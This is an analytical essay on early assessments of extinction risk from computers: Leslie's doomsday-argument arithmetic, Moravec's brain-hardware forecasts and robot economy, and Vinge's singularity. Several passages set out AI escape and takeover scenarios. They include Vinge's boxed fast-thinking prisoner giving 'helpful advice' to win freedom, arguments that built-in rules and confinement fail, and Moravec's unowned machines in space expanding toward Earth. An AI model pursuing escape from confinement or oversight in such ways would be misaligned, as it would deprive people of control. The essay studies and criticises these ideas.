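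The problem came up in a private reply from Leslie to one of the philosopher Quentin Smith's criticisms, which Smith printed in a note to *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (1998), his critical notice of the book. Judging by the reply, Smith had doubted that computer failures could do enough harm to matter in a book about extinction. Leslie answered with a passage from the September 1996 *World Press Review*. In the most extreme forecasts, 45,000 mainframe computers (the large machines used by governments and big companies) would crash, "paralyzing whole societies". An American study estimated that prevention would cost around $600 billion. The Defense Department had warned that the country might be unable to respond to military threats and that some weapon systems could run out of control.

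This is a poor defence of the entry on computers. The passage appeared six months after Leslie's book, so it cannot have been his original evidence, and it describes the forecasts as extreme. Paralysing a society would also not make humanity extinct. The warning about weapons is more relevant, because it suggests how a breakdown could lead to a war that killed far more people than the breakdown itself. But the warning is about a country being unable to respond to threats, which is a different problem from responding to a false alarm.

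On 1 January 2000 some computers failed, mostly in minor ways, and no society was paralysed. The most extreme forecasts did not come true, but governments and companies had spent years correcting their programs. It is therefore impossible to tell from the outcome alone whether the repairs prevented a disaster or only a nuisance.

### Sharing a heading with intelligent machines

Leslie had reason to put these dangers beside replacement by intelligent machines, because in each case people hand over something important to computers and may find it hard to take back. Military planners were already bringing artificial intelligence into systems that could affect the risk of accidental nuclear war. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency proposed a five-year, $600 million programme that included a system to monitor a battle, suggest what to do and send out orders. Borning thought such machines might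 lead to computers largely controlling battles, even nuclear ones.

But the accidents happened because the computers were not intelligent enough. On 5 October 1960 NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, after a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Nobody had considered the moon when specifying the system. A more intelligent machine might have recognised it. Better artificial intelligence could therefore make false alarms rarer while bringing the replacement of humanity closer. However, officers who trusted a better machine might also stop checking it, and officers' checks caught the errors of 1979 and 1980.

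Leslie puts computer accidents and the replacement of humans by computers under one heading, so the false alerts make both dangers look well documented. Neither the false alerts nor the uneventful start of 2000 is evidence about whether computers could overtake humans. The two dangers also need different remedies, since error checks, longer decision times and four-digit years would reduce the danger of accidents but would not hinder a researcher who wanted computers to replace us.

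## What the doomsday argument did to the estimated risk from computers

Leslie first guessed that humanity had about a 5 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries from all the dangers on his list, including computers and nuclear war. In his February 1996 article, he raised this to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument, without pointing to any new danger. The cosmologist Brandon Carter had thought of the argument first but published nothing on it. Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), that Leslie was the first to state it clearly in print, in 1989.

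### The argument with Leslie's figures

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, introduces the argument with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You don't know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the ten-ball urn and 1 in 1,000,000 from the other. If the odds were even before the draw, you should now be 99.999 per cent sure that the left urn holds ten balls.

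Carter and Leslie applied the reasoning about numbered balls to people. Your number is your place in the order of all human births, which is roughly 60 billionth. That is an ordinary place if humanity is about to die out, but a very early one if trillions of people are still to come.

Leslie's article supplies round figures for a calculation, though it does not carry one out. About one in ten of all the humans ever born were alive in 1996, so if extinction came soon, a person picked at random from the whole of history would have a 1 in 10 chance of living then. If humanity lasted, the chance might be only 1 in 10,000. To apply Bayes' rule, you multiply the prior probability of each outcome (its probability before you consider when you live) by the chance of living now if that outcome is the true one, and then divide by the total:

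- Early extinction: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005
- A long future: 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095
- Probability of early extinction: 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.000095) = about 0.98

The doomsday argument raises the estimated risk from 5 per cent to 98 per cent. The 1 in 10 figure is a little too high, because it fits extinction today better than extinction in five centuries. If 12 billion people lived to the age of 80 for five centuries, there would be another 75 billion births, and the people alive in 1996 would be about 1 in 24 of everyone ever born. Using that share instead only reduces the risk to 96 per cent.

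The length of the long future matters much more. Suppose the alternative to extinction in five centuries is extinction in fifty centuries, with the same population of 12 billion. Total births would then be six times as large instead of hundreds of times, and the 5 per cent would rise only to 24 per cent. The argument therefore raises the estimate most for people who expect humanity to colonise the galaxy.

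The physicist Richard Gott published a version of the doomsday argument in 1993 that did not use a list of dangers. He assumed that we are probably not among the first or last 2.5 per cent of all humans, which gives a 95 per cent chance that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion people are still to be born. Bostrom objected that Gott had ignored a good deal of what we know about our prospects besides our birth number. Leslie's version starts from that other knowledge.

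### Why Leslie stopped at 30 or 40 per cent

Leslie reported a risk much lower than 98 per cent. In the article he gave 40 per cent, without explaining why it should not be higher. In the book, as Bracewell quoted it in the Times Higher Education, he put the chance of surviving five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The two figures are closer than they look, because if 70 per cent is the highest chance of survival he would accept, 30 per cent is the lowest risk. Bostrom later gave Leslie's estimate as 30 per cent, and Joy used the same figure in 2000, both without the "perhaps".

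Leslie gave Smith an explanation privately, and Smith printed it in the first note to his critical notice. Leslie put the risk at 5 per cent before considering the doomsday argument and 30 per cent after. He went no higher because he believed that the universe "may well be indeterminist to a significant extent".

In the original urn example, the number of balls is fixed before anyone draws. The number of humans who will ever live is also fixed if the world is deterministic, though nobody knows it, but it may still be open if the world is indeterministic. *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (Franceschi, 2009) describes an urn that fits the indeterministic case better. It holds ten balls, and a coin toss determines whether someone adds 990 more later. If you draw number 5, you learn nothing about the coin toss, because you were drawing from the same ten balls either way. Franceschi based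 the example on an objection by William Eckhardt, who had asked how a random selection could give the right weight to people not yet born.

Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, admitted that the argument is weaker if there is no settled fact about how many humans will ever exist. He thought it could still give us reason not to believe that a long future is "as good as determined". That seems a fair reply to someone who is certain that humans will colonise the galaxy, but it has little force against someone who thinks the matter is open. Bostrom, who rejected the argument on other grounds, did not accept that indeterminism weakened it.

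Leslie discounted the argument heavily. With his round figures, it multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000, but going from 5 to 30 per cent multiplies them by only about eight. Neither the article nor Smith's note contains a calculation that produces the 30 per cent, so the figure is a judgement and not a result of Bayes' rule. Leslie was more cautious still in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (Leslie, 2008), where he allowed that such arguments might not lead to a strongly pessimistic conclusion at all in a non-deterministic world.

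### How much of the risk came from computers

Leslie gave no separate probability for computers in the article. He seems to have given none in the book either, since Bracewell, who wanted the separate probabilities combined, quotes none for computers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that computers replacing humanity accounted for 1 of Leslie's 5 percentage points and all other causes for the other 4. Both kinds of extinction would make our place in human history equally ordinary, so the argument multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

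| | Computers (invented share) | All other causes | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| With Leslie's 30% | 6% | 24% | 70% |
| With Leslie's 40% | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| With Bayes' rule and no discount | 19.6% | 78.5% | 1.9% |

Computers cause one in five early extinctions in every row of the table. The doomsday argument can raise their estimated risk from 1 per cent to almost 20 per cent without any new evidence about computers. A reader who thought intelligent machines were impossible would put the risk at zero both before and after the argument.

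The doomsday argument magnifies a prior estimate of the risk, whether that estimate is good or bad, but does not supply one. Bostrom insists in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that the only legitimate way to get this estimate is to assess the actual threats. Leslie had a record of false alarms to help him estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war, but for the risk of computers replacing humans, he had only researchers' opinions.

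The doomsday argument raises the estimated risk of earlier disasters more than that of later ones. A disaster that killed everyone today would make our position in human history more ordinary than one five centuries from now, by a factor of a little more than two. Leslie expected trouble from computers well before grey goo, so the argument should raise the estimated risk from computers slightly more. But a difference of less than a factor of two hardly matters when the starting figures are guesses.

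Bracewell objected to the separate probabilities and wanted Leslie to combine them year by year. Leslie declined to combine them on the ground that the total risk "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". This is a reason not to add them up, but there are other ways to combine probabilities. Three independent risks of 40 per cent add up to 120 per cent, but the chance of escaping all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent, so the combined risk is 78.4 per cent. To combine the risks year by year, Leslie would have had to give a figure for computers and say when he expected the danger, which the doomsday argument also requires.

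Leslie could have given a better reason for estimating only the total risk. The risks on his list are not independent, since a computer fault could start a nuclear war, and he would have had to invent most of the individual figures. A single guess at the total may be more honest than a calculation based on twenty guesses. But his 30 per cent figure can't be broken down to show how worried he was about computers.

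### Whether the machines count

The calculation so far assumes that replacement by machines, like any other extinction, would leave no later observers who count. Whether that is right depends on the reference class, the set of observers among whom we count ourselves. If the class includes intelligent machines, and the machines that replace us become very numerous, then we are extremely early observers, and our position is as surprising as it would be if humans filled the galaxy.

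With the same invented 1 per cent, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of living now if the machines take over, the figure for replacement becomes 0.01 × 0.0001, or 0.000001. Dividing by the new total gives a probability of about 0.02 per cent. The probability was 19.6 per cent when the machines were left out of the class, so counting them lowers the estimated risk by a factor of 800.

Nobody knew how to decide who should count. Bostrom suggested several possible classes in 1996, including everyone who is conscious and everyone intelligent enough to understand the doomsday argument. If only conscious beings count, the argument makes replacement by conscious machines, which some researchers hoped for, less probable and replacement by unconscious machines more probable. If everyone who can understand the argument counts, that includes intelligent machines that feel nothing, and both kinds of replacement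 become less probable.

In passages of his book that Bostrom quotes, Leslie suggested that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" the problem, because he saw little chance over the next few centuries of transferring human thought-processes to machines in a way that would lead people to call the machines human. Bostrom answered that many people who had thought seriously about the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Leslie's own article had reported similar forecasts, though these did not quite contradict his suggestion, since a computer might overtake us without inheriting anybody's thoughts. But the number of observers depends on how many machines there are and whether they belong in the reference class, not on what people call them.

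He also argued that we can choose the class to suit the question. Before estimating how many red balls are in an urn, you have to decide whether pink ones count, and neither choice is wrong. In the same way, you could include descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence, or ask only about humans like ourselves. On this view, replacement counts as extinction if you ask about biological humans, but as survival if you ask about intelligent life descended from us. *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* uses the wider class, applying the argument to the survival of "the human race or its intelligent machine descendants".

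Different classes can produce different probabilities for the same event. Bostrom's example is the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose this class will die out exactly when humanity does, and you put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 25 per cent. Your place among all humans is very different from your place among people who know about Crick and Watson, so you get two probabilities for humanity dying out by then. Leslie thought that adjusting the prior could deal with awkward classes. Bostrom's argument is stronger, because the prior is an estimate of the danger from wars, diseases and machines, and that danger doesn't change when you choose another class.

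Even if machines fall outside the reference class, the doomsday argument is equally consistent with a massacre and with a change everyone wanted. As Bostrom pointed out, it might show only that people will turn into something else before vastly more humans have been born.

### Dieks's objection

Philosophers disagreed about whether the doomsday argument worked. Smith quotes Antony Flew, who found it "manifestly valid". In *Doom soon?*, Tännsjö (1997) sympathised with the main thrust of Leslie's book but was not convinced by the argument. The philosopher Dennis Dieks made one of the strongest objections in a 1992 paper.

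As Bostrom explains it, a world with more people offers more opportunities to be born. If a long future would contain 1,000 times as many people, your existence favours it by 1,000 to 1, so the odds of early extinction fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 19,000. Taking account of how early you live then multiplies those odds by 1,000, which brings them back to 1 to 19. Leslie's 5 per cent and the invented 1 per cent for computers are therefore both unchanged.

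Leslie replied that people who are never born do not find themselves anywhere. If a machine tossed a coin once and created ten people for heads and one for tails, and nobody else existed, Leslie thought each person created should still consider heads and tails equally likely. In his view, their existence is no evidence about the coin, since they could not have found themselves *not* existing. Dieks's supporters would deny this, so the reply does not settle much.

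Leslie's other reply is more troublesome for the objectors. If a person's existence makes larger populations more probable in proportion to their size, then anyone who allows the slightest chance that the world contains infinitely many observers must become certain that it does, before looking at any other evidence. Bostrom thought this a very serious problem for the objection, though not a conclusive one.

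Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, argued that our ordinary probability judgements already reflect our place in history. Leslie, for example, based his 5 per cent on the bombs, gases and laboratories of the 1990s. Bostrom's 1996 paper offers a possible reply, that a person can know a fact without having noticed everything it implies. Leslie had used the date to identify the dangers, but not to ask how surprising it would be to live so early in history. If Dieks is right, that question should not have changed the estimate, and the risk from computers depended only on what the machines were likely to do.

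## What Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge argued, and which lists used them

By the time Leslie's book appeared in 1996, two writers had published detailed forecasts of what machines would do. Hans Moravec, of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a human brain does and when a robot would match it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the "singularity" because he thought nobody could predict what would follow it.

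### How much computing a brain does

By 1965 computers were proving theorems in geometry and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the machines took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are well organised for it. Humans have been reasoning for perhaps 100,000 years and are not very good at it, so a computer can play chess well long before a robot can reliably move the pieces.

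Moravec concluded that robots failed mainly because their computers were too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought existing computers were fast enough and that researchers lacked the right ideas. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004), McCarthy joked that the job needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If Moravec was right, the trend in computer prices could be used to estimate when intelligent machines would arrive, but nobody could predict when researchers would find the ideas McCarthy thought were missing.

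To use such a chart, he needed a figure for the brain. He got it from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well enough to compare it with a computer program. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, set out the calculation in 1999:

- The retina checks about a million patches of the image for edges and movement, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
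- A robot vision program needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so it would have to run at 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to keep up.
- The brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of retina that do this work. That gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) compared volumes instead of weights and got the same result. Both versions assume that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. In his first book, *Mind Children* (1988), he had scaled up by the number of neurons and arrived at 10 million MIPS. He changed the method because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But larger neurons may not do more computing, and the choice of method changes the answer by a factor of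 ten.

In 1993 Moravec estimated that computer power was growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so a tenfold error would shift the date by less than seven years. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a workshop held in August 1992, where most participants agreed with Moravec that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons were far more powerful than generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak. Even at Moravec's rate, closing that gap would take until about 2059.

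### How the dates moved

Moravec revised his forecast several times. The table follows the history he gave in 2004.

| Date of forecast | Computing power of the brain | Machine that would match it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 million MIPS | A million linked microprocessors, built with an effort like the Apollo programme | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, built with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
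| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 million MIPS | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot*, 1999 | 100 million MIPS | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first two forecasts depended on a government spending billions of dollars on artificial intelligence, which did not happen. Robotics researchers instead used computers of about 1 MIPS until around 1990, and these got much cheaper but not faster. From *Mind Children* onwards, Moravec made only the much safer assumption that ordinary computers would keep getting cheaper.

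Moravec's predicted date hardly changed, although his 1999 forecast required ten times as much computing power at a tenth of the price. He said that a faster fall in prices had made up the difference. According to *Rise of the Robots*, the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during that decade and every year in the 1990s. The hundredfold improvement in his forecast requires between six and seven doublings, which would take less than seven years at the 1990s rate.

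In the same article, Moravec estimated that personal computers were at least a million times too weak, and that "at the present pace" closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years. A millionfold improvement takes 20 doublings, which would take only 20 years at the 1990s rate of one a year. His longer estimate fits the slower rates of earlier decades, and he may have doubted that the 1990s rate would last.

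Moravec expected four generations of robots, as well as hardware that would match the brain's. He raised his requirements for the robots between 1993 and 1999.

| Generation | Dates given in 1993 | MIPS in 1993 | MIPS in 1999 | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Finding its way and handling objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Learning from success and failure |
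| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Rehearsing a task in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Reasoning and understanding language |

In 1993 Moravec estimated that "human-class" robots would have only 3 million MIPS of computing power, although in the same essay he put the human brain at 10 million. By 1999 he used the same figure for both, about 100 million MIPS. This was 33 times his earlier figure for the robots, but he still expected them by 2040.

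Moravec admitted that computing power might not be sufficient for intelligence. If it wasn't, he wrote, people would one day find skills that robots could not master even with computers as powerful as a brain. As evidence that it was sufficient, he pointed to robots with insect-level computers, which behaved like insects. They followed buried wires much as ants follow scent trails, and got lost just as easily when the trail stopped.

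Another of Moravec's examples fits his theory less well. In October 1995 an experimental vehicle called Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the way. Its driving system was built around a 25-MIPS laptop, which on his scale is closer to an insect than to a guppy. If so little computing power can handle most of the driving, the brain may be a poor guide to how much a task requires. That would bring some of his dates forward and make all of them less certain. Grace (2015), who used his figure of 100 million MIPS to estimate when human-level hardware would become affordable, wanted several more estimates that did not depend on his.

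### How people lose their place in the economy

Moravec expected the trouble with robots to start with wages, and he did not expect a war between humans and robots. In *The Age of Robots*, robots take over farming and manufacturing, and people earn a living by selling services to one another. People still have to buy food and goods from the robot industries, but robots do not spend money on entertainment or cosmetic medicine, so money flows into the industries and stays there. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", the robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

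Shareholders would still receive dividends, so everyone else might end up working for them, as townspeople once worked for landowning lords. Moravec thought voters would refuse to live like this and would tax the robot companies, pay everybody a pension and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, who ran the automation division of the National Bureau of Standards, to give all citizens shares in trusts that owned automated industries.

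In this economy taxes and property law keep people alive, because nobody needs their work. In a passage of *Robot* that Joy quoted in 2000, Moravec considered a completely free market, in which robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, raising their prices until people could no longer afford them. To use invented figures, if a hectare of farmland produces $5,000 worth of food a year and a robot company could make $500,000 a year by covering it with solar panels, the company can outbid any farmer. As robot companies buy more farmland, food becomes so expensive that people without property starve without any robot attacking them.

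An economist might reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, people can always find some paid work even if robots are better at everything, because robots would do best to concentrate on whatever they do most efficiently. But Moravec's argument requires only that the wage be too low to buy enough food to live on, and comparative advantage does not rule that out.

Moravec relied on several kinds of law to prevent this outcome. Robots would have no vote, and their designers would give them an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. Law-abiding companies would join forces against any rogue, and antitrust rules would break up companies that grew too large. When Charles Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable.

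Taxes also give companies a reason to leave Earth. Moravec expected them to move their large and dangerous research projects into space, where sunlight and ore are plentiful. If the parent company then failed, its research division would be left without owners, customers or taxes. He called these divisions "Exes", and used the same name for people who had given up their legal status as humans, and their right to live on Earth, in return for unlimited robotic improvement. The Exes would redesign themselves as they liked, and the laws in their programming would gradually lose their force. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten", meaning that others would take its materials and energy. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to people who left Earth too late.

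In the 1993 essay, Moravec still reserved the Earth for ordinary humans. Two years later, he told Platt that the machines in space would use up the matter and sunlight around them and expand towards the Earth. He did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". The machines would have developed in space, beyond the reach of the taxes and laws that had protected people from competition for resources.

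The weak point in this story is the unsupervised research division. A government could require companies to destroy their equipment in space before closing down, or forbid them to send self-improving machines there. Moravec did not show that such rules were impossible. Vinge argued more generally that they would fail, because whoever ignored them would gain an advantage.

### Why Moravec welcomed it

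In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world rather than oblivion, with humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny". A blunter sentence, in which robots "render us extinct in our present form", is often attributed to him, but the wording is Platt's. Elon University classes it as a paraphrase in its database of predictions.

Moravec rejected the word "demise". He told Platt that the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. They would start with goals and knowledge that people had given them, and he expected them to keep many of our values. But children usually replace parents who were going to die anyway, whereas the robots would also replace the human children people could otherwise have had.

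Moravec's second reason uses several of the dangers on Leslie's list. He said that humanity would sooner or later face something it could not deal with, such as a comet, an incurable disease, a change in the climate or an unstable sun. Machines could survive such disasters, he argued, and so could we if we turned ourselves into machines. Moravec was therefore proposing, as a remedy for extinction, something that Leslie listed as a cause of it. His argument is a good one for having some machines that could carry on after a catastrophe, but it gives humans no reason to disappear before one happens.

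Moravec also hoped for a kind of resurrection. He thought machines with enough computing power could trace atomic events backwards and simulate the whole of human civilisation, and that they would want to because we were their origin. This would be resurrection only if enough information about the past survives and a simulated person is the person who died. He also asked whether anybody really wanted thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera".

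Moravec did not believe that people had much say over progress, and compared himself to a mosquito pushing at a rolling boulder. Yet he also told Platt that writing the laws for robot companies would be the most important thing humanity ever did. The laws could not matter that much if people had so little say. If they do matter, people can choose which machines to build, and Moravec needs a better reason to welcome them than that they are inevitable.

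Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas. Geraci and Robinson explain Moravec's optimism by the structure it shares with Jewish and Christian writing about the apocalypse, in which a failing world gives way to a glorious new one. Moravec, who grew up Catholic, told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were not so different from those of early theologians. This resemblance may help explain why he was optimistic about a future in which humanity vanishes, though it does not make his forecast false.

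### Vinge's singularity

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era" would end shortly afterwards. He described four ways in which it might arise:

- Researchers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
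- A large computer network "wakes up" together with its users.
- People become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human brain itself.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, so Vinge based his date on the hardware trend, citing *Mind Children*. Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising intelligent machines "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

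Vinge explained the sudden acceleration by comparing three speeds. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, which takes generations. Humans can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such mental trials faster still could use that speed to design an even better mind, as I. J. Good had argued in 1965. Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be our tool any more than we are the tools of rabbits.

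Vinge did not think the singularity was certain. He thought that if the minority at the 1992 workshop were right about neurons, hardware might stop improving before any machine became intelligent, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so intelligent machines would probably come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. He was closer to McCarthy than Moravec was on this point, since he considered fast hardware necessary but did not expect it to produce intelligence by itself.

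If the singularity was possible, however, Vinge thought nobody could prevent it. Each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so he argued that a country that banned such advances would only ensure that somebody else made them first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. His argument is weaker against an agreement between all countries, which would remove much of the advantage of going ahead, provided that they could detect cheating.

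The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a different safeguard. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology widely known, he accepted that superhuman intelligence was coming but thought people could confine it with physical barriers or rules and examine its results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge was sure that in that time the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

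The masters could refuse any advice they did not fully understand, but they would then lose the most valuable results, and a less careful owner would benefit from them. Vinge's prisoner is also only a fast thinker. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from a mind of a different quality, remarking that a dog's mind might never arrive at a human insight, however fast it ran. If a prisoner that only thinks fast can escape, one whose ideas the masters cannot follow should escape more easily.

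Vinge had a separate objection to rules built into the machine, such as Asimov's. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competition would lead people to buy the more dangerous model even if the rules worked perfectly. Moravec's pensioners depend on such rules. Moravec could have answered that law-abiding companies would act together against a company that left the rules out, which would work as long as that company was weaker than all the rest combined.

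Vinge wrote that the future might be "pretty bad" and, in one sentence, named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He cited Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. He did not give a probability or describe how everyone would die. He then suggested that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, because larger minds might keep minds like ours as components, some of which would only process signals.

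Vinge had hoped to find a safer path in what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to improve people rather than replace them. Among other projects, he proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. But he concluded that this path was not clearly safer, because it might create a "sinister elite" of improved humans. They would still have a deadly competitiveness left over from evolution, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

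Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces today's warnings of extinction to an earlier essay by Vinge, from 1983, that compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. This gives Vinge too much credit, because Butler, Turing and Wiener had warned about machines long before, and Vinge cited Good and the mathematician John von Neumann as forerunners.

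### Gradual succession or sudden break

Moravec expected robots to develop over four decades as commercial products. Customers would return robots that fell down the stairs, manufacturers would correct the fault, and lawmakers would have time to adjust the rules when a company found a way around them. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers responsible for it, who might believe they were only adjusting some parameters. The world could then change completely in a month or two, or in a day or two. If Vinge was right, Moravec's laws would have to work the first time, because lawmakers would have little time to adjust them.

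The difference is partly one of emphasis. Moravec's fourth-generation robots can carry out the order to "make a smarter robot", and he expected them to design their own successors, which is Good's argument. But Moravec placed this step at the end of a long period in which robots had become part of the economy, and he relied on voters to restrain the machines on Earth.

Moravec and Vinge also disagreed less than one might expect about whether to welcome the machines. Vinge told Platt, as praise, that Moravec was beyond the "wildest extremes" of other technological optimists. In his own essay, Vinge allowed that the singularity might bring a golden age and something like immortality, if humans could become their own successors. But he said he would rather have considered it a thousand years in advance than twenty. He ended by doubting that ordinary ideas of good and evil would apply to minds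 that could copy and merge parts of themselves.

By October 2026, a little over four years of Vinge's window remained, and Moravec's 2040 was further off. AI systems were already doing some research on AI. Klainerman mentions AlphaEvolve, which proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that help to train its own underlying language model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own programming software in ways that can improve its later rewriting. He also describes the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released that month, though these are examples of AI doing research on mathematics, not on AI. Klainerman denies that any of this comes close to the self-sustaining acceleration that Vinge predicted, because people still supply the objectives and direct the work. He compares it to the attempt to make a living cell, for which chemists have produced many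 of the components but have not got them to keep one another going. The comparison is a fair warning against mistaking a collection of improvements for a self-sustaining loop, but it does not show that such a loop is impossible. If Vinge was right that the acceleration would come as a surprise, its absence today is little evidence of how near it is.

### Which lists borrowed from them

People who compiled lists of extinction risks could also draw on Drexler and Marvin Minsky. The phrase "grey goo" came from Drexler's book. Minsky expected nanotechnology to provide the replacement brains in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, and he had also written about the dangers. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk lists a 1984 text by Minsky among works on machines that follow their orders with disastrous results.

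The table shows each list's connection to the four authors. "Not established" means that the compiler may or may not have cited the author.

| List | Moravec | Vinge | Minsky | Drexler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, 1979 | Older than *Mind Children* | Older than both singularity essays | Not established | Older than *Engines of Creation* |
| Leslie, 1996 | Perhaps the unnamed expert | Not named in the article; book not established | Perhaps one of the unnamed researchers | "Grey goo", without his name in the article |
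| Petersen, 1997 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Joy, April 2000 | *Robot*, on humans losing the competition with machines | None known | Not established | Self-copying machines |
| Powell and Martindale, October 2000 | Human-level machines by 2040 | None known | People transferring their minds to machines | Grey goo |
| Bostrom, 2001 | Publicised his paper on brain hardware in 1998 | Not established for the draft | Not established | First presented the paper at the institute Drexler co-founded |

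Moravec had the clearest influence. Joy quoted him at length, and *Discover* used his date while making fun of robotics. Bostrom had known Moravec's work for years. *ANNOUNCEMENT* (Bostrom, 1998) publicised the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which contained *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). After it was renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the journal published Bostrom's finished paper on existential risks.

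Drexler had written about superhuman intelligence as well as nanotechnology, but Leslie and *Discover* took up only the grey goo. His work on superhuman intelligence became harder to notice when Vinge's essay was shortened for a magazine. The shortened version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), still reported that Drexler expected superhuman intelligence soon, but left out the statement that he considered it a threat to the human status quo.

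No list before Bostrom's is known to cite Vinge. He would have been less useful to a compiler than Moravec, because he wrote only one sentence on extinction and didn't explain how it would happen. He had also published in conference proceedings and a small magazine, while Moravec had written books for two university presses. But a list that left Vinge out lacked the strongest argument that people might be unable to control the machines.

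Moravec is still the most likely candidate for Leslie's unnamed expert, since Platt wrote that Moravec was laying the groundwork in his own laboratory. He is an imperfect match because Leslie's researchers promised happier computers, while Moravec's case rested on survival, intelligence and escape from the limits of the body. Minsky fits less well because he wanted people to rebuild themselves, not to make way for separate machines. The bibliography and index of names in Leslie's book may help identify the expert more firmly.

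The forecasters had also read one another. Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec and cited Minsky and Drexler, and Moravec kept a copy of Vinge's essay on his website. Leslie's rough count of expert opinion may therefore have included several forecasts derived from the same chart of computer prices.

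## Robots and computers in popular and futurist lists, 1979 to 2000

Asimov, Petersen and *Discover* wrote for readers who knew intelligent machines mainly from novels and films. All three included machines on their lists but spent little time on the robot revolt those readers would have expected.

### Asimov's five classes

In *Las Amenazas de Nuestro Mundo*, the Spanish translation of *A Choice of Catastrophes*, Asimov sorted disasters by how much else would be destroyed with humanity.

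| Class | What happens | Examples from the book | Chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The whole universe becomes uninhabitable | The universe runs down or contracts | 4 |
| Second | The Sun changes and the solar system becomes uninhabitable | The Sun swells into a red giant | 2 |
| Third | The Earth can no longer support life | Impacts, ice ages, loss of the magnetic field | 5 |
| Fourth | Humans die out but other life goes on evolving | Infectious disease, nuclear war | 2 |
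| Fifth | People survive but civilisation does not | Exhausted resources, overpopulation, computers | 2 |

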